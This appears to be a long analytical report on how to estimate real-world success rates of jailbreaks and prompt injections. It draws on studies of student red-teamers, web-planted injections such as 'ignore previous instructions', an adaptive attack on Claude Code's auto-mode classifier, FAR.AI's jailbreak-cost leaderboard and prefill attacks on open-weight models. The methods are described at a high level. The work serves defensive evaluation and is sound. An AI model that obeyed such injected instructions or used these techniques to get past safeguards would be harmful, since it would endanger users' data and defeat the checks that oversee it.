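A developer could sort attacks by technique instead of rating skill, since technique should be easier to recognise. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, for two hours each. The students worked on nine tasks, such as eliciting biased answers or extracting a secret word, and succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations (13.6%). The researchers then labelled the conversations by family of technique.

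| Family | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |

Suppose a developer knows what share *w* of real attacks belongs to each family *k*, and uses these shares to reweight the students' success rates *r*. The shares can't be negative and add up to 1, so the result is an average of the seven rates and has to lie between the lowest and the highest:

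9.4% ≤ Σ_k w_k r_k ≤ 17.2%.

The developer would get a figure in this range whatever the shares are, whether the attackers were bored teenagers or professionals with a month to work. Giarrusso and colleagues also had two categories for plain requests with no technique (6.4%) and attacks using ready-made strings from automated methods (23.5%). Including them widens the range only to 6.4–23.5%, compared with 2–60% in the invented example of reweighting by skill.

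Persistence alone could put the true rate far outside the range. If a student using the least successful family held twenty independent conversations, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.906^20, or about 86%. That student would get the same label as one who stopped after one conversation. To measure persistence, researchers need the whole sequence of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries, along with the rule for when to stop. Public logs are rarely that complete, although WildChat includes scrambled IP addresses that could link some of a person's conversations.

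The students' goal also made a larger difference to their success rate than the family of technique they used. On one task, which was to get around an arbitrary restriction in the model's instructions, they succeeded 48% of the time. A developer who reweighted success rates only by technique family would miss the effect of the goal.

Most conversations had several labels, so the developer would have to treat each combination of families as a separate type for the shares to add up to 1. Some combinations may work much better than any single family, but splitting the conversations this way soon leaves tiny samples. The most effective pair of techniques succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, which is consistent with a true rate from 12% to 54%. Even the gap between the families with the highest and lowest success rates may be partly chance, since the lowest had only 13 successes.

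Labeling techniques automatically is also difficult. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 conversations that had ended in a successful jailbreak, without the final reply, and asked it which techniques had been used. On average it named 22% of the correct technique families, or 26% when given the full list of techniques. Newer models may do better, but a developer who used such labels to reweight attack success rates in 2025 would have relied on largely wrong estimates of each technique's share.

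### Is there a ceiling on skill?

Creo and colleagues' best evidence for a ceiling is that the chatbot's replies became less toxic after June 2023, but users didn't respond with more toxic or more complex messages over the following months. In an arms race, we would expect more elaborate attempts. This is reasonable evidence that ordinary users of a free chatbot didn't escalate. However, people who wanted erotica could have gone elsewhere, and a few determined attackers would hardly affect the averages.

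They also tested whether any of their complexity measures follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are relatively common. None did, and they conclude that complexity is bounded. That doesn't follow, because the alternatives they tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either, although extreme values are rarer in them than in a power law.

People can use jailbreaks they couldn't have invented. Creo and colleagues warn that the current balance is fragile because researchers could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that laypeople then copy. Copying might take little skill, judging by the 28 jailbreaks tested in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Most came from experienced red-teamers, including specialists at the British and American government institutes for AI safety, and 19 used ciphers. All 28 work as templates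 that a simple program can apply to any request, so someone who obtained one wouldn't need the skill it took to design it.

The skill an attacker needs has probably changed too. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), simple single-prompt jailbreaks increasingly fail as models improve, while attackers who adapt to the model's refusals remain a credible threat. In 2023, people could often succeed by pasting a prompt from a forum, so they had little reason to try anything harder. A developer can't tell from their conversations how many of them would have learned to adapt if pasting had stopped working.

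### Prompt injections on the open web

More recent evidence exists for prompt injection, because attackers who target AI agents through web pages have to leave their attacks where others can find them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and added results from two other search services. After checking the matches, they had 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections.

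Many of the 15,387 injections weren't attacks in the usual sense. The largest group, 8,894, aimed to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage. About 4,100 tried to protect personal data or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 tried to expose bots, for instance by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Only 13 tried to steal information. A developer who treated them all as one threat population would be grouping website owners defending their content with people trying to steal from someone.

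Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, giving each model the page in four different formats and asking it to summarise the page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed-source ones, and it reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text. Some of the failures were unrelated to safety and happened because the page was too long for the model to process.

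This is much closer than the 33% to a success rate for real attacks, since website owners and users wrote the injections and people checked the results. It still isn't a deployment rate. Khodayari and colleagues sampled from distinct prompts, so a template that appears 3,504 times had no more weight than one that appears once. They know how common each template is, so they could reweight the results to get a rate for the average injection on the web. A rate for the average injection that an agent encounters would also require data on which pages agents visit. Also, a model that writes a strange summary might not take a harmful action.

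Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, reports a similar search that found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and site owners trying to guide or deter AI agents. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and attackers made little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Attackers can apparently take a while to copy expert methods, at least when doing so requires more than pasting a prompt into a chat window.

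Both searches started from known phrases, so they were biased toward people who use those phrases. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for this reason, and point out that a site could show an injection only to AI agents and hide it from the archive. Searches like these would miss an attacker who avoided the obvious wording, and a search for toxic messages would miss a polite attacker.

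The mix of attackers may also be changing quickly. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, and expects attacks to become both more common and more sophisticated. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August criminals were developing tools for such attacks. If those tools spread, people with little skill could launch much better attacks than those in the October 2025 archive.

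## Claude Code's auto mode: fixed test attacks and an adaptive attacker

Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues and Google found on the web were crude. An evaluator can store attacks like these and run them against every new system, but a skilled attacker can study one system and design an attack for it. Both approaches produced results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks in August 2026. The stored attacks never succeeded, while an attack designed for Claude Code succeeded in most of its few runs.

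Claude Code reads files and web pages and runs commands on the user's computer. With manual approval, it asks the user before taking potentially risky actions. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) decides whether to allow them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for individual and team plans on 7 August and gave test results to justify it.

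### Which test gave zero

Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. A successful attack would have led the agent to do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and the results were the same for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

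The attacks did work against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the coding tool Codex. Of 720 attacks, 42 (5.83%) succeeded when an automatic reviewer checked the agent's actions, and 137 (19.03%) succeeded when the agent had full access. So Claude's clean result doesn't just reflect ineffective attacks.

The test is weaker evidence about auto mode itself. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and rarely worked on its successors even without auto mode. Anthropic also notes that Trajectory Labs used its own browser tool, without the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions, and says the results describe the underlying model rather than a complete product.

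The system card for Opus 5 reports another attack success rate of zero, which is easy to confuse with this one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, again with auto mode on. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5.

### What 720 failures rule out

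If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the success rate below 0.42% with 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack. If all ten runs always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be 4.1%. A correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same scenario would give a bound of about 0.8%.

Even 4.1% may be too low, because the 72 scenarios came from one evaluator and one target model. Several may share a technique, which would leave fewer than 72 independent trials. The repeats also give little information about any single scenario, since ten straight failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% for that attack.

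### A few runs of a new attack

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), wanted to see whether the Trajectory Labs result would hold against an attack designed for this system. The attack leads Claude Code through actions that each look reasonable until it runs an attacker's code while handling material from a website.

Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts behind the reported 60–80% success rate. The main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. The 95% confidence interval is 15% to 95% for three successes in five runs and 28% to 99% for four. The 60–80% range covers only the three observed rates, so it greatly understates the uncertainty.

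The higher figure, 80%, is also the best result from three configurations. If each had a true success rate of 60%, there would be about a 71% chance of at least one succeeding in four or more of its five runs. Crosley notes that the researcher described these as small samples rather than a general attack success rate, but the 80% figure spread more widely than that caveat.

Although the samples are small, the new attack must be far more effective than the average stored attack. If it worked only 0.42% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million. At 4.1%, the chance would be about one in 1,600.

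### Why both results can be right

The bounds of 0.42% and 4.1% apply to the average success rate of attacks like those in the test. The 60–80% figure applies to a few versions of one attack, when Claude Code is already handling the attacker's material. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the two exercises had different goals, conditions and success criteria, so they estimated different quantities for a system with the same name.

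The new attack also differs in kind from the 72 scenarios in the commissioned test, which were all prompt injections. The software developer Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated it as a prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that the model never follows a malicious instruction from the website. Willison now calls it a "confused environment attack" because the harm comes from how the attacker has arranged the material around the agent. A safeguard that looks for planted instructions could stop all 72 test attacks and still miss this one.

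Suppose that attacks with no counterpart in the test make up a share ε of all the attacks on Claude Code. The overall success rate is then

(1 − ε) × r_test + ε × r_new,

where r_test is the success rate of the familiar attacks and r_new that of the unfamiliar ones. If r_test is zero and r_new is 60%, the overall rate is 0.06% when one attack in 1,000 is unfamiliar and 6% when one in ten is. Trajectory Labs' result is compatible with both.

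Reweighting can't distinguish between them, because the test has no success rate for the unfamiliar attacks. Adding the new runs to the data would give a rough value for r_new but not for ε. A developer who could show that unfamiliar attacks make up at most 5% of the total could still put an upper bound on the overall rate by assuming they all succeed. With the 0.42% bound for the rest, the overall bound would be 5.4%. Nearly all of that comes from the 5%, so running the stored attacks more often would barely lower it.

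A demonstration like this proves that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often people will try it or how much work it takes to find. For some decisions, knowing that the attack is possible is enough. Someone deciding whether to leave company passwords on a machine where Claude Code reads untrusted websites has to consider an attacker who uses the best attack they can find or copy. The relevant success rate is the rate for that attack, and 720 failures of other attacks don't lower it.

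The harm also depends on what happens after the attacker's code runs. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but according to the passage that Willison quotes, auto mode blocked the command. An attack success rate would reflect the classifier's mistake in allowing the attack but not its mistake in blocking the cleanup, which could determine how much damage the attacker does.

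### Anthropic's reply and the use of fixed tests

Anthropic responded to the report by saying that the behaviour was working as designed, not a vulnerability to fix, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*. In Crosley's fuller account, Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and said that nobody should expect a classifier to catch determined attacks built from individually harmless steps. On this view, the real security boundary comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access.

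The researcher thought Anthropic sent a mixed message by publishing a rate of 0.00% and then declaring a successful attack out of scope. Crosley thinks the reply is honest and the mistake was marketing the number as a property of the product. That seems right. Anthropic's announcement did warn that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended manual review for high-stakes changes, but readers are more likely to remember a zero than a warning near the end of a long post. The advice about isolation is sound whatever the attack success rate is, because isolation limits the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet.

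Auto mode may still be safer than having people approve commands themselves. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but in real use people approve 97% of requests. The result supports replacing habitual approval with a classifier, but it has little bearing on attacks in which no single command looks dangerous.

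Fixed attacks are most useful as regression checks, which test whether a change has broken something that used to work. The developer runs the same attacks before and after the change and compares the results. Since the attacks are identical, a difference in the results can't come from a different mix of attackers, and the developer doesn't need to know how common each attack is outside the test.

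Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that Claude Code's auto mode had missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo ran it on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The new misses could not have been identified from the overall rates, and Apollo found them only because it had repeated the same attacks. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

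The 72 scenarios from Trajectory Labs could serve the same purpose, within limits. If these attacks succeeded 1% of the time against a future version of Claude Code and the runs were independent, 720 attempts would almost certainly include at least one success. At a rate of 0.1%, they would include none about half the time. The scenarios can't show further improvement because the success rate is already zero, and they would lose much of their value if developers began tuning the classifier to them. Developers can add each newly discovered attack to the set to guard against its return, but the next new attack may again have no counterpart there.

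### What knowledge of the target adds

The attack on Claude Code differed from the stored attacks in both type and how closely its designer had fitted it to the target, so comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of knowing the target. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compares attackers who differ only in what they know. It analyses 1,342 recorded runs in which five models were exposed to malicious instructions hidden in a skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads for a task. The malicious instructions came in six versions, or templates.

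A static attacker used the same template every time. A generic adaptive attacker looked at the results of half the runs and picked one template to use against all five models. A targeted attacker knew which model it faced and picked a template for each. Bhatti and Vaddina scored the attackers' choices on the other half of the runs and averaged the scores over 200 random splits.

| Attacker | Success rate | Runs in which the model flagged the attack |
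|---|---|---|
| Static | 70.3% | 6.2% |
| Generic adaptive | 70.2% | 6.3% |
| Targeted | 80.6% | 2.3% |

Generic adaptation, which uses no knowledge of the target, did no better than the static attacker, whose template was already the most successful in the collection. This comparison therefore can't show that generic adaptation is useless.

Knowing the target appears to raise the average attack success rate by about ten percentage points. Most of that increase comes from one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, where the rate rose from 53.9% to 95.7%. The rate rose from 50.4% to 62.9% for GPT-5.4, fell slightly for GPT-4o, and stayed the same for the other two models. For those two, the targeted attacker chose the same static template.

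Even the average gain may not be real. The recorded runs don't cover every template equally under every software configuration, so comparing templates partly means comparing configurations. The gain fell from 10.35 points without matching to 3.75 when Bhatti and Vaddina compared only runs with the same index number, and to 1.31 when they also matched the sandbox setting (95% interval −3.6 to 8.2). They regard pairing by index number as arbitrary because the paired runs have nothing else in common. When they matched on software configuration instead, the change in success depended on how they weighted the groups of runs, since a few small groups had extreme rates.

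Suppose, hypothetically, that knowing the target raises the success rate by 2 percentage points in a group of 95 runs and lowers it by 20 points in a group of 5. Overall, that knowledge raises the rate by 0.9 points if every run counts equally, but lowers it by 9 points if both groups count equally. A developer would need to know how common each configuration is in deployment to apply either figure to real attackers.

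In these data, knowing the target reliably helped the attacker avoid detection by one model but did not reliably increase its success rate. With matched configurations, targeting lowered the share of runs in which the model flagged the attack by about 4 points under both weightings, and neither interval included zero. The whole drop came from GPT-5.4, which flagged 22.6% of attacks from the static attacker and 3.0% from the targeted one. The drop was similar when detection was measured with a fixed list of words instead of the judge's verdict.

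Whether fewer flags lead to more harm depends on the rest of the system. Bhatti and Vaddina used the records to simulate a defence that hands a task to another model whenever the original model flags nothing. The attacker who avoided flags reduced the estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 points, because one of the replacement models resisted every template except the static one. Without that model, the same attacker increased the estimated harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points.

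These attackers could only choose among ready-made templates, and the runs covered only one kind of harm, data theft. Someone who can invent new attacks might gain much more from knowing the target. Bhatti and Vaddina warn that a result against one of their attackers doesn't transfer to another.

Anyone with a Claude Code subscription can get much of this knowledge by practising on the product before attacking somebody else's copy, although they won't know what files the victim has or which extra safeguards are in place. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Crosley reports that a version released on 1 September narrowed what auto mode approves without asking. Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that this would stop the August attack, so someone would have to rerun it to find out whether the 60–80% figure still holds.

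## FAR.AI's price of a jailbreak and attackers who choose their model

Someone who finds one AI system too hard to break can often try another. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI safeguards, began ranking models by how much it costs to break them reliably. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the first results. Two of the four models broke for under $300, and the other two withstood the attacks. If attackers also compare models, the safeguards on one model affect who attacks it and who attacks its competitors.

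### Searching for a reusable jailbreak

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the model's answers.

The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages.

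1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain, and advanced in a domain if it succeeded on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain, and advanced if they succeeded on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

This standard fits an attacker who wants to reuse one attack across many questions, as someone working through the steps of making a weapon might. The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

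| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and the first is harder to find when the jailbreaks are near-copies of each other than when the same number are unrelated. Timm and colleagues also estimated the expected cost of finding a first jailbreak. Their attacker tries each attack on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. Finding a jailbreak this way has an expected cost of $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skips the eight-request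 test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

Those ranges leave out biology, where no random attack was universal against any of the four models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical results don't support that claim, because $58 is the price of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, not necessarily all of them.

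Where the search found nothing, Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to set a lower bound of $14,200 on the cost. The bound is the same for biology on Grok as for every domain on Claude Fable 5, so it reflects the limit of what the test could detect rather than the strength of each model. It also assumes that the attacker searches the same pool of static attacks.

The judge's errors may explain some of the zeros in biology. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third at random, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average and would usually fall short of the 75% threshold. However, the miss rate comes from only 60 successes, and ten expert attacks did pass in biology against the older Grok 4.3. For Claude and GPT, the labelled sample contained no real successes, so the judge's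 miss rate on those models is unknown.

### What the price leaves out

Timm and colleagues say their figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. For anyone else, they offer the figures as a comparison of difficulty, not as an absolute price.

The tester's skill makes a large difference. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone picking at random from the expert's list would need an average of 1.3 tries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini, compared with 16 and 56 for someone combining techniques at random. Both kinds of attack did best against the same model and mostly in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten model-domain pairs. The ranking of these pairs may therefore carry over to attackers of different skill much better than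 the prices do, at least for static attacks.

The price also covers API fees but not labour. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Seven hours of work by an expert charging $150 an hour would cost $1,050, several times the API fees for finding a jailbreak for Grok. A hobbyist might count that time as free.

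Attackers also risk losing their accounts. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* treats monitoring and access control as safeguards separate from a model's training, but FAR.AI's cost formula has no term for a ban. Suppose each harmful prompt has a 1% chance of triggering a ban. Screening 16 random attacks on eight requests each takes 128 prompts, and about 72% of accounts would be banned before the screening finished. The attacker could open new accounts, but the price should then include the cost of those accounts.

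Even a complete price would be a poor measure of harm, because a cheap jailbreak may produce useless answers. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

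### When one success is enough

Some attackers need only one plan, not a reusable jailbreak. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office ran covert tests of whether each of four chatbots would help plan either a bombing or an attack on the power grid. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), all four produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. ChatGPT and Claude failed this test, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models withstood FAR.AI's. The versions may have differed, but FAR.AI's test also set a higher bar for the attacker, requiring a method that works on three-quarters of all requests.

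Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. These are its figures for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The models are newer than those FAR.AI tested, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But a model could have rates like these and still have no universal jailbreak, if different attacks work on different requests.

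A rate per attempt can also hide large differences between attackers. In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. Only 1,179 contestants, or 26%, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of at least one break, and contestants sent more than 1,200 on average. The contestants must have differed greatly in skill, choice of target or number of messages sent.

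### One known technique

Differences in what attackers know can matter even more. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in October 2026, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately reduced the model's ability to help with hacking.

Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro for FAR.AI in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used one known technique. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) had already published a large study of this kind of attack in February, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*.

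Let *k* be the share of attackers who know the technique and use it. If all attackers make the same number of requests and the rest ask directly, the overall success rate is

99.4% × k + 0.3% × (1 − k).

The overall rate is 1.3% if 1% of attackers know the technique, about 10% if 10% know it, and about 50% if half do. These figures are somewhat high because they use the highest result, 99.4%. The overall rate is close to *k*, the share of attackers who know the technique, which no test of the model measures.

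The share can grow as people pass the technique on. With a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer's service, the developer can respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But as FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test*, nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

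### Attackers who leave for an easier model

An attacker can respond to strong safeguards by switching to another model instead of another technique. Attacker shares recorded before a release may therefore not hold after it, as with the role-players who switched to ciphers.

In an invented example, models A and B each face 450 casual attackers and 50 determined ones. On both models, casual attackers succeed 10% of the time and determined attackers 60%. That makes 75 successes on each model, an overall rate of 15%. A's developer then releases a safer version, while B stays the same. On the new version of A, casual attackers succeed 2% of the time and determined attackers 30%.

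| Who moves from A to B | Success rate on A | Successes on A | Successes on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.8% | 24 | 75 | 99 |
| 400 casual attackers | 16% | 16 | 115 | 131 |
| 40 determined attackers | 2.6% | 12 | 99 | 111 |

A developer who reweighted the test results by the old shares would forecast 4.8%. If most of the casual attackers leave, the real rate is 16%, higher than before the release, even though the new version is safer against both types. If most of the determined attackers leave, perhaps because they have heard that B is weaker, the rate falls to 2.6%. This is the lowest of the three rates for A, but more attacks succeed overall than if everyone had stayed.

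A's logs aren't enough to determine how much misuse the new version prevented, because they don't record what happened to the people who left. If the 400 casual attackers had given up instead of moving to B, A's success rate would still be 16%, but there would be 91 successes in total instead of 131.

The attack success rate against A can also change without any change to A itself. If B's developer strengthens B's safeguards, some of B's attackers may return to A, changing the mix of skills among A's attackers. Forecasting the rate for one model therefore requires some knowledge of its competitors' safeguards.

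An attacker who can use any model needs to pay only what it costs to jailbreak the cheapest one. Among the four models FAR.AI tested, Grok had the lowest expected cost for a first chemical jailbreak, at $102. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times as expensive to break wouldn't raise that attacker's cost. Biology looked better in July, since none of the four had a cheap universal jailbreak there. By November, attackers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, because the technique FAR.AI tried on it worked in every domain.

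Not every attacker can switch models. An attacker who wants to steal files from a company that uses Claude Code has to get past Claude Code, because the victim chose the software. At most, the attacker can look for a victim who uses something weaker. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon can switch more easily, because they can ask any chatbot.

### Do real attackers switch?

FAR.AI argues in its launch post that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) agree in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that attackers will turn to a more permissive model. Their company, Scale AI, tested six models in September with 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. An open-weight model did worst, giving harmful help on 44% of the prompts, while the best two closed models did so on less than 1%. So attackers have a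 lot to gain by switching models, but neither article has data on how many do.

In one prominent case, however, the attackers used a closed model with safeguards even though open-weight models were available. Oathout and colleagues mention this case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations.

Capability is a plausible reason. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones at cyberattacks for most of 2025. Attackers who switched to an open-weight model would still have lost capability in July 2026, when NIST, the American standards agency, published results for the earlier Kimi K3. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step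 28.5.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three of AISI's new simulated networks. A group choosing its tools now would lose much less capability by switching from a closed model than one choosing in 2025, so the earlier case is weak evidence about what attackers do today.

To get better evidence, researchers would have to follow the same people from one company's service to another's. Each developer sees only that an account has become inactive, which could mean that its owner gave up, moved to a competitor or opened a new account. If the owner moved to an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer has a record of what they did next.

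## A misuse safety case that turns red-team effort into expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty of jailbreaks in time, rather than in dollars as FAR.AI did, and combines this with estimates of how long real attackers would keep trying. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm, and argues that safeguards keep the harm the assistant adds per year below a chosen threshold. The argument covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

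The red team only has to be at least as good as these novices at getting past safeguards, so that the time it takes is a lower bound on theirs. This is a weaker assumption than the transport formula's, which requires attackers of the same type to succeed equally often in both settings. But it gives the developer an upper bound on the harm rather than an estimate, and only if the other inputs are also chosen cautiously.

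### From hours to annual harm

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that cover the steps towards the harm. Each red-teamer tries to get the guarded assistant to fulfil the requests, in any order, and a grader scores its answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's). The results are plotted as a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests the assistant had fulfilled after a given amount of working time, which an attack success rate would not show.

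Constant bans would interrupt the search, so the developer leaves the red team's accounts open. It tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds the time that opening a new account would have taken. A separate team measures this delay by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't try.

The calculation has seven inputs, of which the red team supplies one. The values in this example are invented.

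| Input | Source | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, attempts per year | Experts | 100 |
| *T*, time an attacker spends | Experts | 4 weeks (80 attackers), 8 weeks (15) or 16 weeks (5) |
| *D*, damage per success | Experts | $100 million |
| p_none(t), chance of success without the assistant | Experts | See below |
| p_pre(t), chance of success with the unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of its capabilities | See below |
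| *Q*, requests per week to the unguarded assistant | Experts, using the same tests | 10 |
| *E*(r), extra time to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Red team | r/10 weeks |

An attacker needs r/Q weeks to make *r* requests to the unguarded assistant, and r/Q + E(r) weeks if there are safeguards. The model assumes that the attacker has made the same progress either way:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

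where p_post is the chance of success with the guarded assistant. In the example, 80 requests take 8 weeks without safeguards and 16 weeks with them. Someone who spends 16 weeks with the guarded assistant therefore has the same chance of success as someone who spends 8 weeks with the unguarded one.

The annual risk in each situation is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt,

where f_T is the distribution of time spent. With three groups of attackers, the integral is just a weighted average. (Two weeks with the unguarded assistant is too short to succeed, so four weeks with the guarded one is too.)

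| Time spent | Attempts | No assistant | Unguarded assistant | Guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 80 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 weeks | 15 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 16 weeks | 5 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes | | 0.175 | 1.9 | 0.35 |
| Expected harm | | $17.5 million | $190 million | $35 million |

The guarded assistant adds $17.5 million a year in harm beyond what would happen anyway, compared with $172.5 million for the unguarded one. If the threshold is $20 million, the developer can release the guarded assistant.

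### How far the answer moves

That decision is fragile, as a few changes to the inputs show:

| Change to the example | Harm added per year |
|---|---|
| None | $17.5 million |
| Five of the four-week attackers persist for 16 weeks | $27.5 million |
| The assistant's release inspires 50 extra attempts | $35 million |
| Three times as many attempts, with or without the assistant | $52.5 million |
| Getting past the safeguards takes half as long | About $69 million |

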